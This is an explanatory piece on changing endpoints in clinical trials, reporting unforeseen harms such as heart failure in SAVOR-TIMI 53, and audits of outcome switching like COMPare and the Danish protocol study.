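In an open-label trial, doctors know which treatment each patient receives, but the totals for each treatment group can still be kept secret. E20 strongly recommends keeping them from participants, investigators and the sponsor.

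### Three questions about a proposed change

Evans's test for a proposed change is whether the decision is independent of the trial's own data. He asks:

1. Where did the new information come from?
2. Has anyone reviewed interim data on the endpoint, or on something related to it?
3. Who is making the decision?

He considers the last question the most important. Sponsors and investigators may be poor choices even without a formal interim analysis, because they form impressions from the patients they see.

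PROactive compared the diabetes drug pioglitazone with placebo in 5,238 patients. Its primary composite endpoint included deaths, heart attacks, strokes, leg amputations and procedures on blocked arteries, and the difference between the groups was not significant (hazard ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.02). The investigators emphasised a shorter composite of death, heart attack or stroke, for which the hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98). Critics pointed out that this composite was not among the endpoints listed in an earlier paper on the trial's design. The investigators replied that their executive committee had noticed it was missing from the original analysis plan and had added it to a revised plan before unblinding.

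By that account, nobody had seen the results by group, which removes the most serious reason for suspicion. The answers to Evans's other two questions are weaker, because the change did not come from new outside evidence and the trial's own leadership made it. A dated, public version of the revised plan would have let readers check the timing. Blinding also does not determine how much weight the shorter composite should get. It was a secondary endpoint in a trial that had missed its primary one, and it would still have been secondary if the investigators had listed it from the beginning.

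**Post-CABG** compared two cholesterol-lowering regimens in patients who had had bypass surgery. The investigators deliberately started without a primary endpoint. They planned to X-ray the patients' arteries at entry and five years later, and decided in the meantime how to measure the change. No participant would have a second X-ray before the five years were up, so nobody could choose a measure to suit the results.

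Evans does not recommend this in general, and it would be harder to justify for harms. Deaths and side effects start to accumulate in the first week, so investigators who waited five years to define a safety endpoint would be choosing it while those events were already occurring.

The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin in about 22,000 male American doctors. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping early because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths, the primary endpoint. The committee could already see that the doctors taking aspirin were having fewer heart attacks. The FDA declined to use this result to approve aspirin for preventing a first heart attack, because heart attacks were not the planned primary endpoint.

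Promoting heart attacks to primary endpoint would have failed Evans's test, because the idea came from the trial's own results. The final count was 139 heart attacks on aspirin and 239 on placebo, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a million trials. Even a search through a hundred outcomes would almost never find a difference that large by chance. The effect was very probably real, so the rule against promoting endpoints was unlikely to prevent a false finding here. But the trial's early end left a separate safety question open. There were 23 strokes from bleeding on aspirin and 12 on placebo, too few to establish whether aspirin caused the excess, which a longer trial might have done.

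### Blinded changes that worked

A trial's own data can prompt a change without revealing anything about the treatment. The EQUATOR Network quotes the report of CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol after a heart attack. The trial's primary endpoint was death from any cause. During a masked analysis, the monitoring board noticed that too few patients were dying for the trial to reach its planned power. The steering committee added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for cardiovascular disease, which would produce more events.

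After the change, the investigators had to divide the 5% significance threshold between the two endpoints, and they gave nearly all of it to the new one. The groups did not differ significantly on that endpoint. Deaths fell from 15% to 12%, with a p-value of about 0.03. That would have met the original threshold, but it did not meet the small share left for deaths. This is fairly good evidence that the committee had not seen the results, since it would have had no reason to tighten a threshold that the drug was about to meet.

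A change to the plan is easier to defend when it is based on evidence from outside the trial. The EQUATOR Network also describes two eczema trials whose investigators had planned to detect a 3-point difference on a symptom scale. New research from outside the trials suggested that smaller differences mattered to patients, so the investigators lowered the target to 2.5 points. This made the trials more demanding to run, because each now needed 303 participants instead of 200.

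A regulator can also ask for a change. *Box 11 Exemplar on reporting item 6b*, from a guide to reporting adaptive trials, quotes DAWN, a stroke trial that tested a procedure for removing clots. The trial promoted patients' functional independence at 90 days from a secondary to a co-primary endpoint after the FDA requested the change 30 months in, "when the trial was still blinded". Patients and their doctors knew who had received the procedure, so "blinded" here can only mean that the people assessing outcomes did not know the treatment, or that the decision-makers had not seen the results by group. The FDA's 2019 guidance avoids the terms "blinded analysis" and "unblinded analysis" because of this kind of confusion. An amendment should instead specify who had seen which data.

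### Blinded adjudication and the RECORD trial

Blinded adjudication offers some protection when a trial cannot hide the treatment, if staff remove any mention of it from the records they send to the reviewers. However, the reviewers can judge only the cases they receive, and doctors who know which treatment a patient got usually decide which cases to send.

The best-known dispute about this weakness concerns RECORD, an open-label trial of rosiglitazone, the diabetes drug whose apparent heart risk led to the FDA's 2008 ceilings. The drug's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had begun the trial before the FDA set those ceilings. In it, 4,447 patients added either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to their existing treatment. The primary endpoint was cardiovascular death or hospital admission for a cardiovascular cause. In 2009 the investigators reported such events in 321 patients on rosiglitazone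 and 323 in the comparison group, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). The upper limit was below the planned margin of 1.20.

Critics objected that knowing which drug a patient takes may affect whether a doctor admits that patient to hospital. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, went through individual case records and reported that the trial had mishandled many possible events, and that the errors tended to favour rosiglitazone. Blinded reviewers could not have corrected for cases that were never sent to them.

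The FDA required a new adjudication, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. Its blinded reviewers searched the records again for deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and found few additional events. The hazard ratio for a composite of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke moved from 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) to 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17). In 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions on the drug.

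The new adjudication largely resolved the concern that biased handling of the records had produced the result. It could not recover events that hospitals never recorded, or correct for any differences in care that arose because doctors knew which treatment their patients were receiving. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.13, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.59, so the trial did not rule out a sizeable increase. The reviewers also did not re-examine heart failure, which had been about twice as common on rosiglitazone.

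Investigators running an open-label trial can reduce the problem by having a computer select every death, hospital admission and raised troponin result for review, instead of letting the treating doctors choose the cases. They should put those triggers and the adjudicators' criteria in the protocol, because changing either changes the endpoint.

### Current rules for amendments

SPIRIT 2025 assumes that investigators will probably amend the protocol. Every version should have a date and an identifier and list the changes since the last one. Investigators should report important amendments to the ethics committee and the registry as they occur, and describe them again in the published results. CONSORT 2025 still requires the published report to declare and explain important changes, and applies this rule to unplanned analyses as well as outcomes. This disclosure helps readers tell a legitimate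 amendment from outcome switching.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives an example of such a record, the fifth amendment to a trial protocol, made in March 2022. The amendment replaced the duration of mechanical ventilation after surgery with the share of patients who needed it for more than seven days. The stated reason was that hospitals recorded prolonged ventilation very reliably in an existing database. The reason is sensible, but the quoted entry does not say whether anyone had seen ventilation results by group. Someone who had seen them could have chosen the seven-day cut-off to get the result they wanted. Evans wants the final report to state who made the decision and whether the data were unblinded, and the amendment itself could easily include both facts.

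Regulators are more lenient about changes that were planned in the protocol. An adaptive design sets out in advance how interim data may alter the trial. The FDA's 2019 guidance gives the example of REST, a rotavirus vaccine trial in up to 100,000 infants. REST was designed to measure the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and included planned interim analyses of that harm. The guidance also allows a sponsor to choose the primary endpoint from interim results if the protocol contains the rule for choosing and the statistical test accounts for the choice.

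If the idea for an unplanned change came from comparing the groups, the guidance strongly discourages sponsors from acting on it before meeting with the FDA, unless patients' safety requires it. If the idea came entirely from outside the trial, a well-motivated change does not affect the validity of the statistics, and the FDA will often accept it. Proving where the idea came from is difficult, but it is much easier for a sponsor that never had access to the interim comparisons than for one that had access and says it ignored them.

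The newer E20 draft covers only adaptations that investigators specify before the trial starts. It excludes changes based on outside information and amendments that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results. None of the five kinds of adaptation it discusses is a change of endpoint. The FDA still listed E20 as a draft in May 2026. Anyone changing a safety endpoint mid-trial therefore has to rely mainly on the 2019 guidance, E9 and the reporting standards.

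The table below combines these rules with Evans's questions. Where the sources leave room for judgement, the table uses the stricter option, because a mistaken change to a safety endpoint can hide a harm.

| Situation | Change the endpoint? | What the investigators should do |
|---|---|---|
| No participant has joined | Yes | Issue a new protocol version and correct the registry entry. |
| New evidence from outside the trial, and the decision-makers have seen no results by group | Usually | Ask an outside panel to decide. Amend the protocol, analysis plan and registry, with the date, the reason and a list of who had seen what. |
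| Fewer events than expected across all participants | Sometimes | First check whether the pooled figure hints at a difference between groups. Consider a longer or larger trial before a new endpoint. |
| The protocol contains a rule for choosing the endpoint at an interim analysis | Yes, under that rule | Have an independent committee apply it, and use a test that allows for the choice. |
| The blind review finds an ambiguous definition | Clarify it | Settle the wording before unblinding. Amend the protocol if the clarification changes which events count. |
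| The decision-makers have seen interim results by group | No | Keep the original endpoint and report the proposed one as exploratory. |
| An unexpected harm appears during the trial | Not the existing endpoint | Protect participants at once, and report the new harm separately. |
| The results by group are known | No | Report the planned analysis first, and label any other as chosen afterwards. |

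## Reporting harms the plan did not foresee

The strongest objection to fixing safety endpoints in advance is that investigators may miss the most important harm, because they choose endpoints from the harms they already suspect. VIGOR's investigators, for example, carefully defined stomach injury but planned no separate analysis of heart attacks.

### Heart failure in SAVOR-TIMI 53

Saxagliptin is a diabetes pill that the FDA approved in 2009. To meet the agency's 1.3 ceiling for cardiovascular risk, its makers paid for a trial called SAVOR-TIMI 53. The investigators randomised 16,492 people with type 2 diabetes to saxagliptin or placebo and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. All of them had cardiovascular disease or several risk factors for it. The review *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the main results.

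| Outcome | Saxagliptin | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or ischaemic stroke (primary) | 7.3% | 7.2% | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.27 (1.07–1.51) |

Saxagliptin passed the safety test easily, but about 60 more patients were hospitalized for heart failure on saxagliptin than on placebo. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is a different condition from a heart attack, so the primary endpoint did not include it.

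The investigators had specified hospital admission for heart failure as a secondary endpoint. It was also part of their main secondary composite, which, according to *Antidiabetic treatment with gliptins*, combined it with cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke, admission for unstable angina and procedures to open the heart's arteries. The composite occurred at similar rates in the two groups because the other events diluted the excess of heart failure admissions. The harm was visible only in the separate results for heart failure. The investigators reported those results and mentioned the harm in the conclusion of their 2013 article.

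The finding could still have been due to chance. Its p-value was 0.007, and among ten independent outcomes, at least one would reach that level by chance about 7% of the time. The investigators knew of no mechanism by which the drug could cause heart failure, according to *Cardiovascular outcome trials for diabetes drugs Saxagliptin and SAVOR-TIMI 53*. The excess risk also faded after 10 or 11 months. A follow-up analysis, *Heart failure, saxagliptin, and diabetes mellitus* (2014), found the largest increase in risk in patients with previous heart failure, kidney disease or high levels of natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases.

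A smaller trial might have missed the increase in heart failure admissions. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the investigators planned for 1,040 primary events and raised enrolment from 12,000 to 16,500 when events came in too slowly. A trial with only the 611 events needed to test the 1.3 ceiling would have recorded about 265 heart failure admissions instead of about 520. With the same ratio of 1.27, the interval would have run from just under 1.00 to about 1.61, so the difference would not have been significant.

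Regulators acted on the secondary result. They advised caution in prescribing saxagliptin, according to *Impact of DPP-4 Inhibitors in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus and Heart Failure*. In April 2016 the FDA added a warning about heart failure to the labels of saxagliptin and a related drug, alogliptin, but left both drugs on the market. Alogliptin had also passed its own cardiovascular trial, and a post hoc analysis of that trial found no effect on heart failure.

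### Sorting harms into tiers

SAVOR's investigators had thought to count heart failure. Trials usually handle harms that nobody has thought of with a tiered plan, which Crowe and colleagues recommended in 2009 on behalf of a drug-industry working group. The plan fixes a method of analysis for every adverse event, including unexpected ones, based on how much the investigators knew beforehand and how often the event occurs.

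*Evaluation of etoricoxib in patients undergoing total knee replacement surgery*, a trial of a painkiller related to celecoxib, shows how this works.

| Tier | Analysis | Events in the etoricoxib trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1: suspected harms | Test each as a stated hypothesis | Swelling, high blood pressure, heart failure, and side effects of opioids such as nausea and constipation |
| 2: other common events | Compare the groups, allowing for the number of comparisons | Any other event that affected at least four patients in one group |
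| 3: rare events | Experts examine each case | Any other event that affected fewer than four patients in every group |

A comparison between groups reveals little about rare events. If a drug has no effect and three patients in a trial with two equal groups develop liver failure, there is a one in eight chance that all three were taking the drug. A doctor who reads the case records can learn more, such as whether a patient had hepatitis, or whether the liver recovered after the patient stopped taking the drug.

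The plan has to fix the tier 1 list and the cut-off between the other two tiers before unblinding. Otherwise, an analyst could move an inconvenient harm out of tier 1, just as they could demote a primary endpoint. Crowe and colleagues also wanted sponsors to write a safety plan for the drug's whole development programme and update it as evidence came in. A harm that first appears in tier 2 or 3 of one trial can then enter tier 1 of the next, where investigators test it on new data.

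### Trading false alarms against missed harms

A single trial can produce several hundred types of unplanned event (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*). If statisticians test each type at the usual 5% level, many harmless differences will look significant. Mehrotra and Heyse (2004) warn in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* that these false alarms can needlessly complicate the safety record of a safe drug or vaccine. Reporting confidence intervals instead of p-values does not help, because a reader who looks for intervals that exclude "no effect" will find just as many false alarms.

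With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction cuts a trial's power from 80% to about 50%, as calculated earlier. With 200 tests, power falls to about 20%, because each p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 200, or 0.00025.

Mehrotra and Heyse proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of flagged events that are false alarms. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, has three steps:

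1. Rank the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a tolerable rate *q*, and compare the *k*-th smallest p-value with *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is no higher than its limit, and flag that event and every event ranked before it.

With 200 events and a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the tenth smallest. The test becomes more lenient as more events have small p-values.

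Suppose a drug truly increases 10 of the 200 types of event, and the trial has 80% power to detect each in a single test. If the events are independent, each method would give roughly these results on average:

| Method | Real harms flagged, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 9.5 |
| False discovery rate of 20% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
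| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 |

The best method depends on the purpose. A false alarm leads to extra investigation and may put patients off a useful drug, while a missed harm continues to injure people. For a first screening, a rate of 20% or even no correction is easy to defend if a flag leads to further study, not a verdict. The plan should state the rate, because an analyst who chose it after seeing the results could pick 10% instead of 20% to drop an unwelcome flag.

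The calculation also shows why investigators should name a suspected harm in advance. If heart failure in SAVOR had been one of 200 unplanned events, its p-value of 0.007 would have been low enough to flag it at the 10% rate only if at least 13 other events were also flagged.

Coders already group adverse events by body system, and some methods use these groups to gain statistical power. A drug that damages the gut will probably increase several digestive complaints, so a rise in one makes a rise in another more credible. But these methods may discount a real harm if nothing else in the same body system changes. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues found 18 such methods but could not say which works best. An earlier review of 73 methods for analysing adverse events found no evidence that trial statisticians were using them.

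### What investigators have to report

US law requires more than the planned endpoints. For trials it covers, the regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, require three tables on ClinicalTrials.gov, each with separate counts for every treatment group:

- all serious adverse events
- other adverse events that affect more than 5% of any group
- deaths from any cause

The first two tables cover both anticipated and unanticipated events. An event is serious if, for example, it causes death or leads to a hospital stay. Sponsors must also state how they collected data on adverse events and over what period. They must label each outcome as primary, secondary, other pre-specified or post hoc. If a drug is not yet approved for any use, the sponsor can generally delay posting results for up to two years after certifying that it is still developing the drug.

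These rules would have revealed the heart failure admissions in SAVOR even if nobody had made them an endpoint, but they would not reveal that a drug raises the rate of lasting dizziness from 2% to 4% unless the dizziness was serious.

Under CONSORT Harms 2022, the reporting standard for journal articles, investigators should fully define their planned outcomes, for harms as well as benefits, and explain how they identified any harms they had not planned to report, including the rule for selecting them. Many articles do not meet this standard. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* applied the checklist to eight trials and found a median adherence of 50%, although seven of the eight predated the checklist. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery had fully defined their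 outcomes.

### Harms recorded but not published

*Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) compared the adverse events that investigators recorded with those they published. It covered 21 trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, for nerve pain and seven trials of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for bipolar depression.

The researchers had clinical study reports, the long accounts that companies write for regulators, for six of the gabapentin trials and two of the quetiapine trials. Lawsuits had made these reports available. According to *The Benefits and Challenges of Using Multiple Sources of Information*, AstraZeneca, which makes quetiapine, declined a request for more reports, and requests to Pfizer, which makes gabapentin, produced none. No public source listed all the adverse events in the company's report of the same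 trial, or even all the serious ones.

Mayo-Wilson, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), in *Harms were detected but not reported in six clinical trials of gabapentin*, reanalysed the individual patient records from the six trials. Harms to the nervous system were more common than earlier reports had suggested. Grouping related events strengthened the evidence of these harms and revealed possible harms to digestion, breathing and other functions. The journal articles had therefore made gabapentin's harms seem more uncertain than the data warranted.

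Some recorded harms go unpublished because publications list only events that meet a frequency cut-off. In *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, Mayo-Wilson, Fusco, Hong and colleagues (2019) collected the rules that publications used to choose which events to list, and applied them to the full company reports. One quetiapine trial had recorded 316 types of event.

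| Rule for listing an event | Types of event listed |
|---|---|
| No rule (the company's full report) | 316 |
| At least 1% of any treatment group | 126 |
| At least 2% of any treatment group | 67 |
| At least 10% of patients on quetiapine, and twice as frequent as on placebo | 5 |

Every public account that stated a rule for that trial used the last one. The researchers found no evidence that anyone chose any of the rules in advance, in this trial or the others. A strict rule may be an honest attempt to leave out events the drug did not cause, so this does not prove that authors picked rules to hide harms. Lawyers suing Pfizer had supplied some of the gabapentin documents and financed a fund that supported two of the researchers, but the counts come from the manufacturers' own reports.

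A reporting cut-off chosen after the results are seen can easily leave out a harm. Suppose 48 of 1,000 patients on a drug become confused, against 15 of 1,000 on placebo. The risk ratio is 3.2, with an interval from about 1.8 to 5.7, so the increase is clearly significant. An author who sees these figures and then decides to list only events that affect "at least 5%" of a group leaves out confusion, because it affected 4.8%. A rule that events must be at least twice as frequent on the drug as on placebo can leave out even very common harms. If 30% of patients have headaches on the drug and 16% on placebo, the drug causes 140 extra cases per 1,000 patients, but headaches are not listed because the rate did not double.

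Publishing every harm makes an important one hard to spot in a list of 316. Investigators can post the full list in a registry and use a shorter table in the article, with the cut-off and the grouping of terms fixed in advance. The earlier CONSORT guidance on harms discouraged frequency cut-offs altogether. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms* suggests agreeing on a core set of harms for each drug, chosen for their importance to patients as well as their frequency.

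### Adding and removing harms after unblinding

Investigators may add a harm to their report after seeing the results if they label it as a late addition, but they may not remove one. An added harm may turn out to be a coincidence, but because it is labeled, readers can treat it as a hypothesis and wait for another trial. If investigators remove a real harm, readers have nothing to question or follow up.

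A harm added to the report after the results are seen can still mislead. A rival company or hostile critic could search hundreds of events for one that looks bad, so whoever reports the harm should also state how many events they examined. A late finding that the drug *reduces* some side effect is a claim of benefit, so the stricter rules for benefits apply.

Investigators should also report an added harm separately, because a composite can hide it. In SAVOR, the main secondary composite hid an increase in heart failure.

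## Checking published results against the original plan

To find out whether investigators kept to their plan, a reader has to compare the published report with a dated copy of the plan. *COMPare*, a University of Oxford project, did this for 67 trials and spent between one and seven hours on each.

### The steps of an audit

1. Collect the article and its appendices, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the registry entry. On ClinicalTrials.gov, earlier versions of an entry are under "History of Changes".
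2. Find out when the first participant joined and when anyone first saw results by group, and date every version of each document against both events. The plan to check against is the last version from before the first participant joined. A change made after that but before unblinding still needs an explanation.
3. List every planned endpoint with its definition, rank, time point and analysis.
4. Search the article and appendices for each endpoint, allowing for different wording. Then list any endpoints in the article that are not in the plan.
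5. Classify each discrepancy. An endpoint may be missing, new, promoted, demoted or redefined.
6. Look for a statement in the article that declares and explains the change.
7. If the results are available, work out whether the change made the product look better.

Auditors should check analyses as well as endpoints against the original plan. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of investigators who plan to compare all patients in their assigned groups, but publish a comparison of only those who followed the protocol. When the endpoint is a harm, this change could exclude patients who stopped taking the drug because it made them ill.

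One of the trials the COMPare researchers checked was of sofosbuvir-velpatasvir, a treatment for hepatitis C. The table shows how they classified five of the trial's planned endpoints.

| Planned endpoint | In the article | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events (primary) | 1 of 624, given as a secondary endpoint | Demoted |
| No detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended | Only the result for the fourth week of treatment | Missing |
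| No detectable virus during treatment, up to week 8 | Results for weeks 2 and 4 only | Time point changed |
| Change in the amount of virus since the start | The starting average, but no later average | Missing |
| Patients in whom the treatment failed to control the virus | Given | Correct |

The demoted endpoint measured safety, but its result was reassuring and the article reported it in full, so the demotion did not hide anything.

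### How often primary endpoints change

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, compared published trials with the protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Of the 102 published trials they found, 82 had a defined primary endpoint. In 51 of those 82 (62%), the investigators had changed, added or omitted at least one primary endpoint. None of the articles mentioned an amendment.

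Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, used registry entries instead. They examined 323 trials from leading journals in three fields of medicine. Investigators had registered a clear primary endpoint before the trial ended in only 147 cases, and 46 of those (31%) had a discrepancy between the registered and published outcomes.

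Later audits mostly covered single fields. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) covers cancer drugs. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022) and *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) use similar methods. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers gastroenterology, and *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* covers malaria. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, October 2026) compares the first and latest registry versions of each trial.

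| Audit | Compared | Primary endpoint changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 82 trials | 51 (62%) |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 trials | 46 (31%) |
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | 216 trials | 39 (18%) |
| Pellat and colleagues | 101 trials | 23 (23%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | 212 trials | 104 (49%) |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | 285 trials | 76 (27%) |
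| *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias* | 466 articles | 222 (48%), fully or partly |
| Forbes and colleagues | 54 trials | 26 (48%), high-impact changes only |

Investigators explained the changes in only 16 of the 104 COVID-19 trials, four of the malaria articles and none of the 23 colorectal cancer trials.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 such audits, covering 6,314 studies. The average discrepancy rate was between 29% and 37% for primary endpoints and between 50% and 75% for secondary endpoints. Results varied so much between audits that a new one could plausibly find a primary-endpoint rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

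### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation probably comes from what auditors count as a change. Forbes and colleagues found some substantive change in 51 of 54 trials (94%), but this included more precise wording and new secondary endpoints. Counting only high-impact changes, such as replacing a primary endpoint, roughly halves the rate. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado classified 19 of their 39 cases as minor, for example where investigators had registered several primary endpoints and published one. Excluding those cases lowers their rate from 18% to 9%.

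In 21 of the 104 COVID-19 trials, only the time point or the unit of measurement differed from the original plan. Leaving them out lowers the discrepancy rate from 49% to 39%. Auditors of safety endpoints should count such cases, because a shorter window can exclude late harms, as it did in the celecoxib trial CLASS.

The percentage also depends on which trials are counted. The 62% that Chan and colleagues found would have been 50% if they had divided by all 102 trials, including the 20 that never defined a primary endpoint.

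Auditors also have to choose which version of the registry entry to use. Investigators can edit an entry after publication to match the article, and an auditor who checks only the latest version will then find nothing wrong. Among the sleep trials with substantive changes, 61% had them recorded after the last participant's primary measurement, and another 37% after publication. Some of these edits were probably harmless, since every trial in the sample had posted results, and investigators have a reason to describe endpoints more precisely when they post results. The two reviewers also initially disagreed about how serious the changes were in about a quarter of the trials.

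Most audits do not separate declared changes from undeclared ones. In the 2023 review, 57 of 89 articles gave no figures on disclosure, so the pooled rates include an unknown number of legitimate amendments.

### The COMPare project

The COMPare researchers wanted to correct individual articles as well as count discrepancies. They checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting standard. The researchers compared each article with a protocol from before the trial began if one was public, and otherwise with the registry entry. If an article declared a change, they counted it as correct reporting.

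Investigators correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary endpoints and 55% of the 818 secondary endpoints they had planned. They also added 365 endpoints without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy, and the researchers who checked the trials sent the journal a letter about each of the 58.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
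|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals* | 5 | 5 online, two of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online |

Only one article received a formal correction of its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

Editors at NEJM replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that they lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The COMPare researchers answered that authors had found room for hundreds of unplanned outcomes, and that few readers would spend hours on a comparison. NEJM also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the audit of the hepatitis C trial. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. In another, they defended the journal against a criticism the researchers had not made.

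*Annals* editors objected that registry entries are often vague or outdated, and said they relied mainly on protocols. This is reasonable in principle, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One article said its trial's protocol was available on request, but when the COMPare researchers asked for it, the drug company Gilead told them it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the article's statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring protocols to publish alongside trials. It told journalists that it had planned the change before COMPare raised its concerns.

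Twenty teams of authors also replied to the 23 published letters, according to the companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. Some argued that the discrepancies had not affected their main results, or that they had no motive to manipulate them. Others questioned the critics' standing. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three said their mistake was failing to update the registry afterwards, though updating it would have made the discrepancy harder to find.

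One trial team objected to the way the researchers counted time points. The team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and the researchers recorded 21 unplanned outcomes because CONSORT treats each time point separately. The objection has some merit, since readers may assume that 21 new outcomes means 21 new subjects of measurement, and this one trial contributed about 6% of the project's total. But the researchers were right that an author free to choose among time points can pick the most favourable one.

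The 87% figure measures compliance with a reporting rule. It includes trials with a single undeclared secondary endpoint, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusions. Their coding seems careful, since they knew of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, although others may have gone unnoticed. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and declared both.

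### Distinguishing a discrepancy from bias

A discrepancy is evidence of bias only if the results influenced it. Auditors rarely know what the investigators were thinking, so they look for a pattern in the direction of the changes. Of the 51 trials with discrepancies in the Danish study, 16 had changes that favoured statistically significant results, 14 had changes that favoured nonsignificant ones, 11 had changes in both directions, and 10 could not be classified. This is hardly any evidence that investigators made changes to get significant results.

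Mathieu and colleagues found a much clearer pattern. They could judge the direction of the change in 23 of their 46 cases, and 19 of those changes favoured significant results. If changes were equally likely to go either way, 19 or more of the 23 would favour significant results only about once in 770 times. But Pellat and colleagues found that only 6 of 16 assessable changes in colorectal cancer trials made the results look better.

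*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2019 study of 389 trials in which those with altered primary endpoints reported larger treatment effects. These studies suggest that results influence some endpoint changes, but they cannot show which ones, because carelessness and poor planning would also produce many discrepancies.

Auditors checking whether an endpoint change favours the sponsor need a different test for harms, because a sponsor usually wants a harm result to be nonsignificant. Suppose investigators replace a primary endpoint that showed a significant increase in liver injury with one that showed a nonsignificant change in blood pressure. Auditors who looked only for moves towards significance would count this as a change against the sponsor's interest. Pellat and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting a newly introduced, nonsignificant safety endpoint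 as favourable to the treatment.

### What audits have found about harms

Authors report harms less completely than benefits. In the Danish study, 43 of the 72 trials that measured harms (60%) omitted at least one harm outcome from the results entirely. In the median trial, 65% of harm outcomes and 50% of benefit outcomes were reported in too little detail to combine with other studies. Of the 49 investigators who answered a questionnaire, 42 initially denied having any unreported outcomes, although the documents showed that all 42 did.

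Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, repeated the comparison of published results with original plans for trials funded by the Canadian government. According to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, they found that 16 of 26 trials had at least one unreported harm outcome.

One Danish finding seems to contradict the idea that authors hide harms. The odds of full reporting were 4.7 times higher for a statistically significant harm outcome than for a nonsignificant one (95% interval 1.8 to 12.0). If authors fully reported half of the nonsignificant outcomes, they would fully report about 82% of the significant ones. Authors may find nonsignificant results uninteresting, and several gave this as their reason for omitting outcomes.

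But the estimate comes from only 18 trials, and it does not show which treatment the significant results favoured. A drug company would want to publish a significant reduction in side effects. The researchers also had to exclude 36% of harm outcomes because they did not know whether the results were significant. A significant harm that a trial's publications left out entirely would often have been excluded for this reason.

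More recent articles are also incomplete. Kapp and colleagues judged that 36 of 251 COVID-19 trial reports (14%) described harms adequately and that 55 gave no results for harms. Pellat and colleagues found adequate descriptions in 13 of 101 colorectal cancer trials. Both used strict criteria. An article could fail for not stating how staff had collected reports of harm, so failing does not mean that authors concealed anything.

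Comparing lists of endpoints cannot reveal a harm that was never an endpoint. An auditor then needs the patients' records.

### Study 329

Study 329 compared the antidepressant paroxetine with placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. But paroxetine had not significantly outperformed placebo on either of the protocol's two primary endpoints or any of its six secondary ones. The article relied on other measures of depression that the protocol did not list. The investigators maintained that they had chosen these measures before unblinding. With a dated public plan, readers could have checked that claim.

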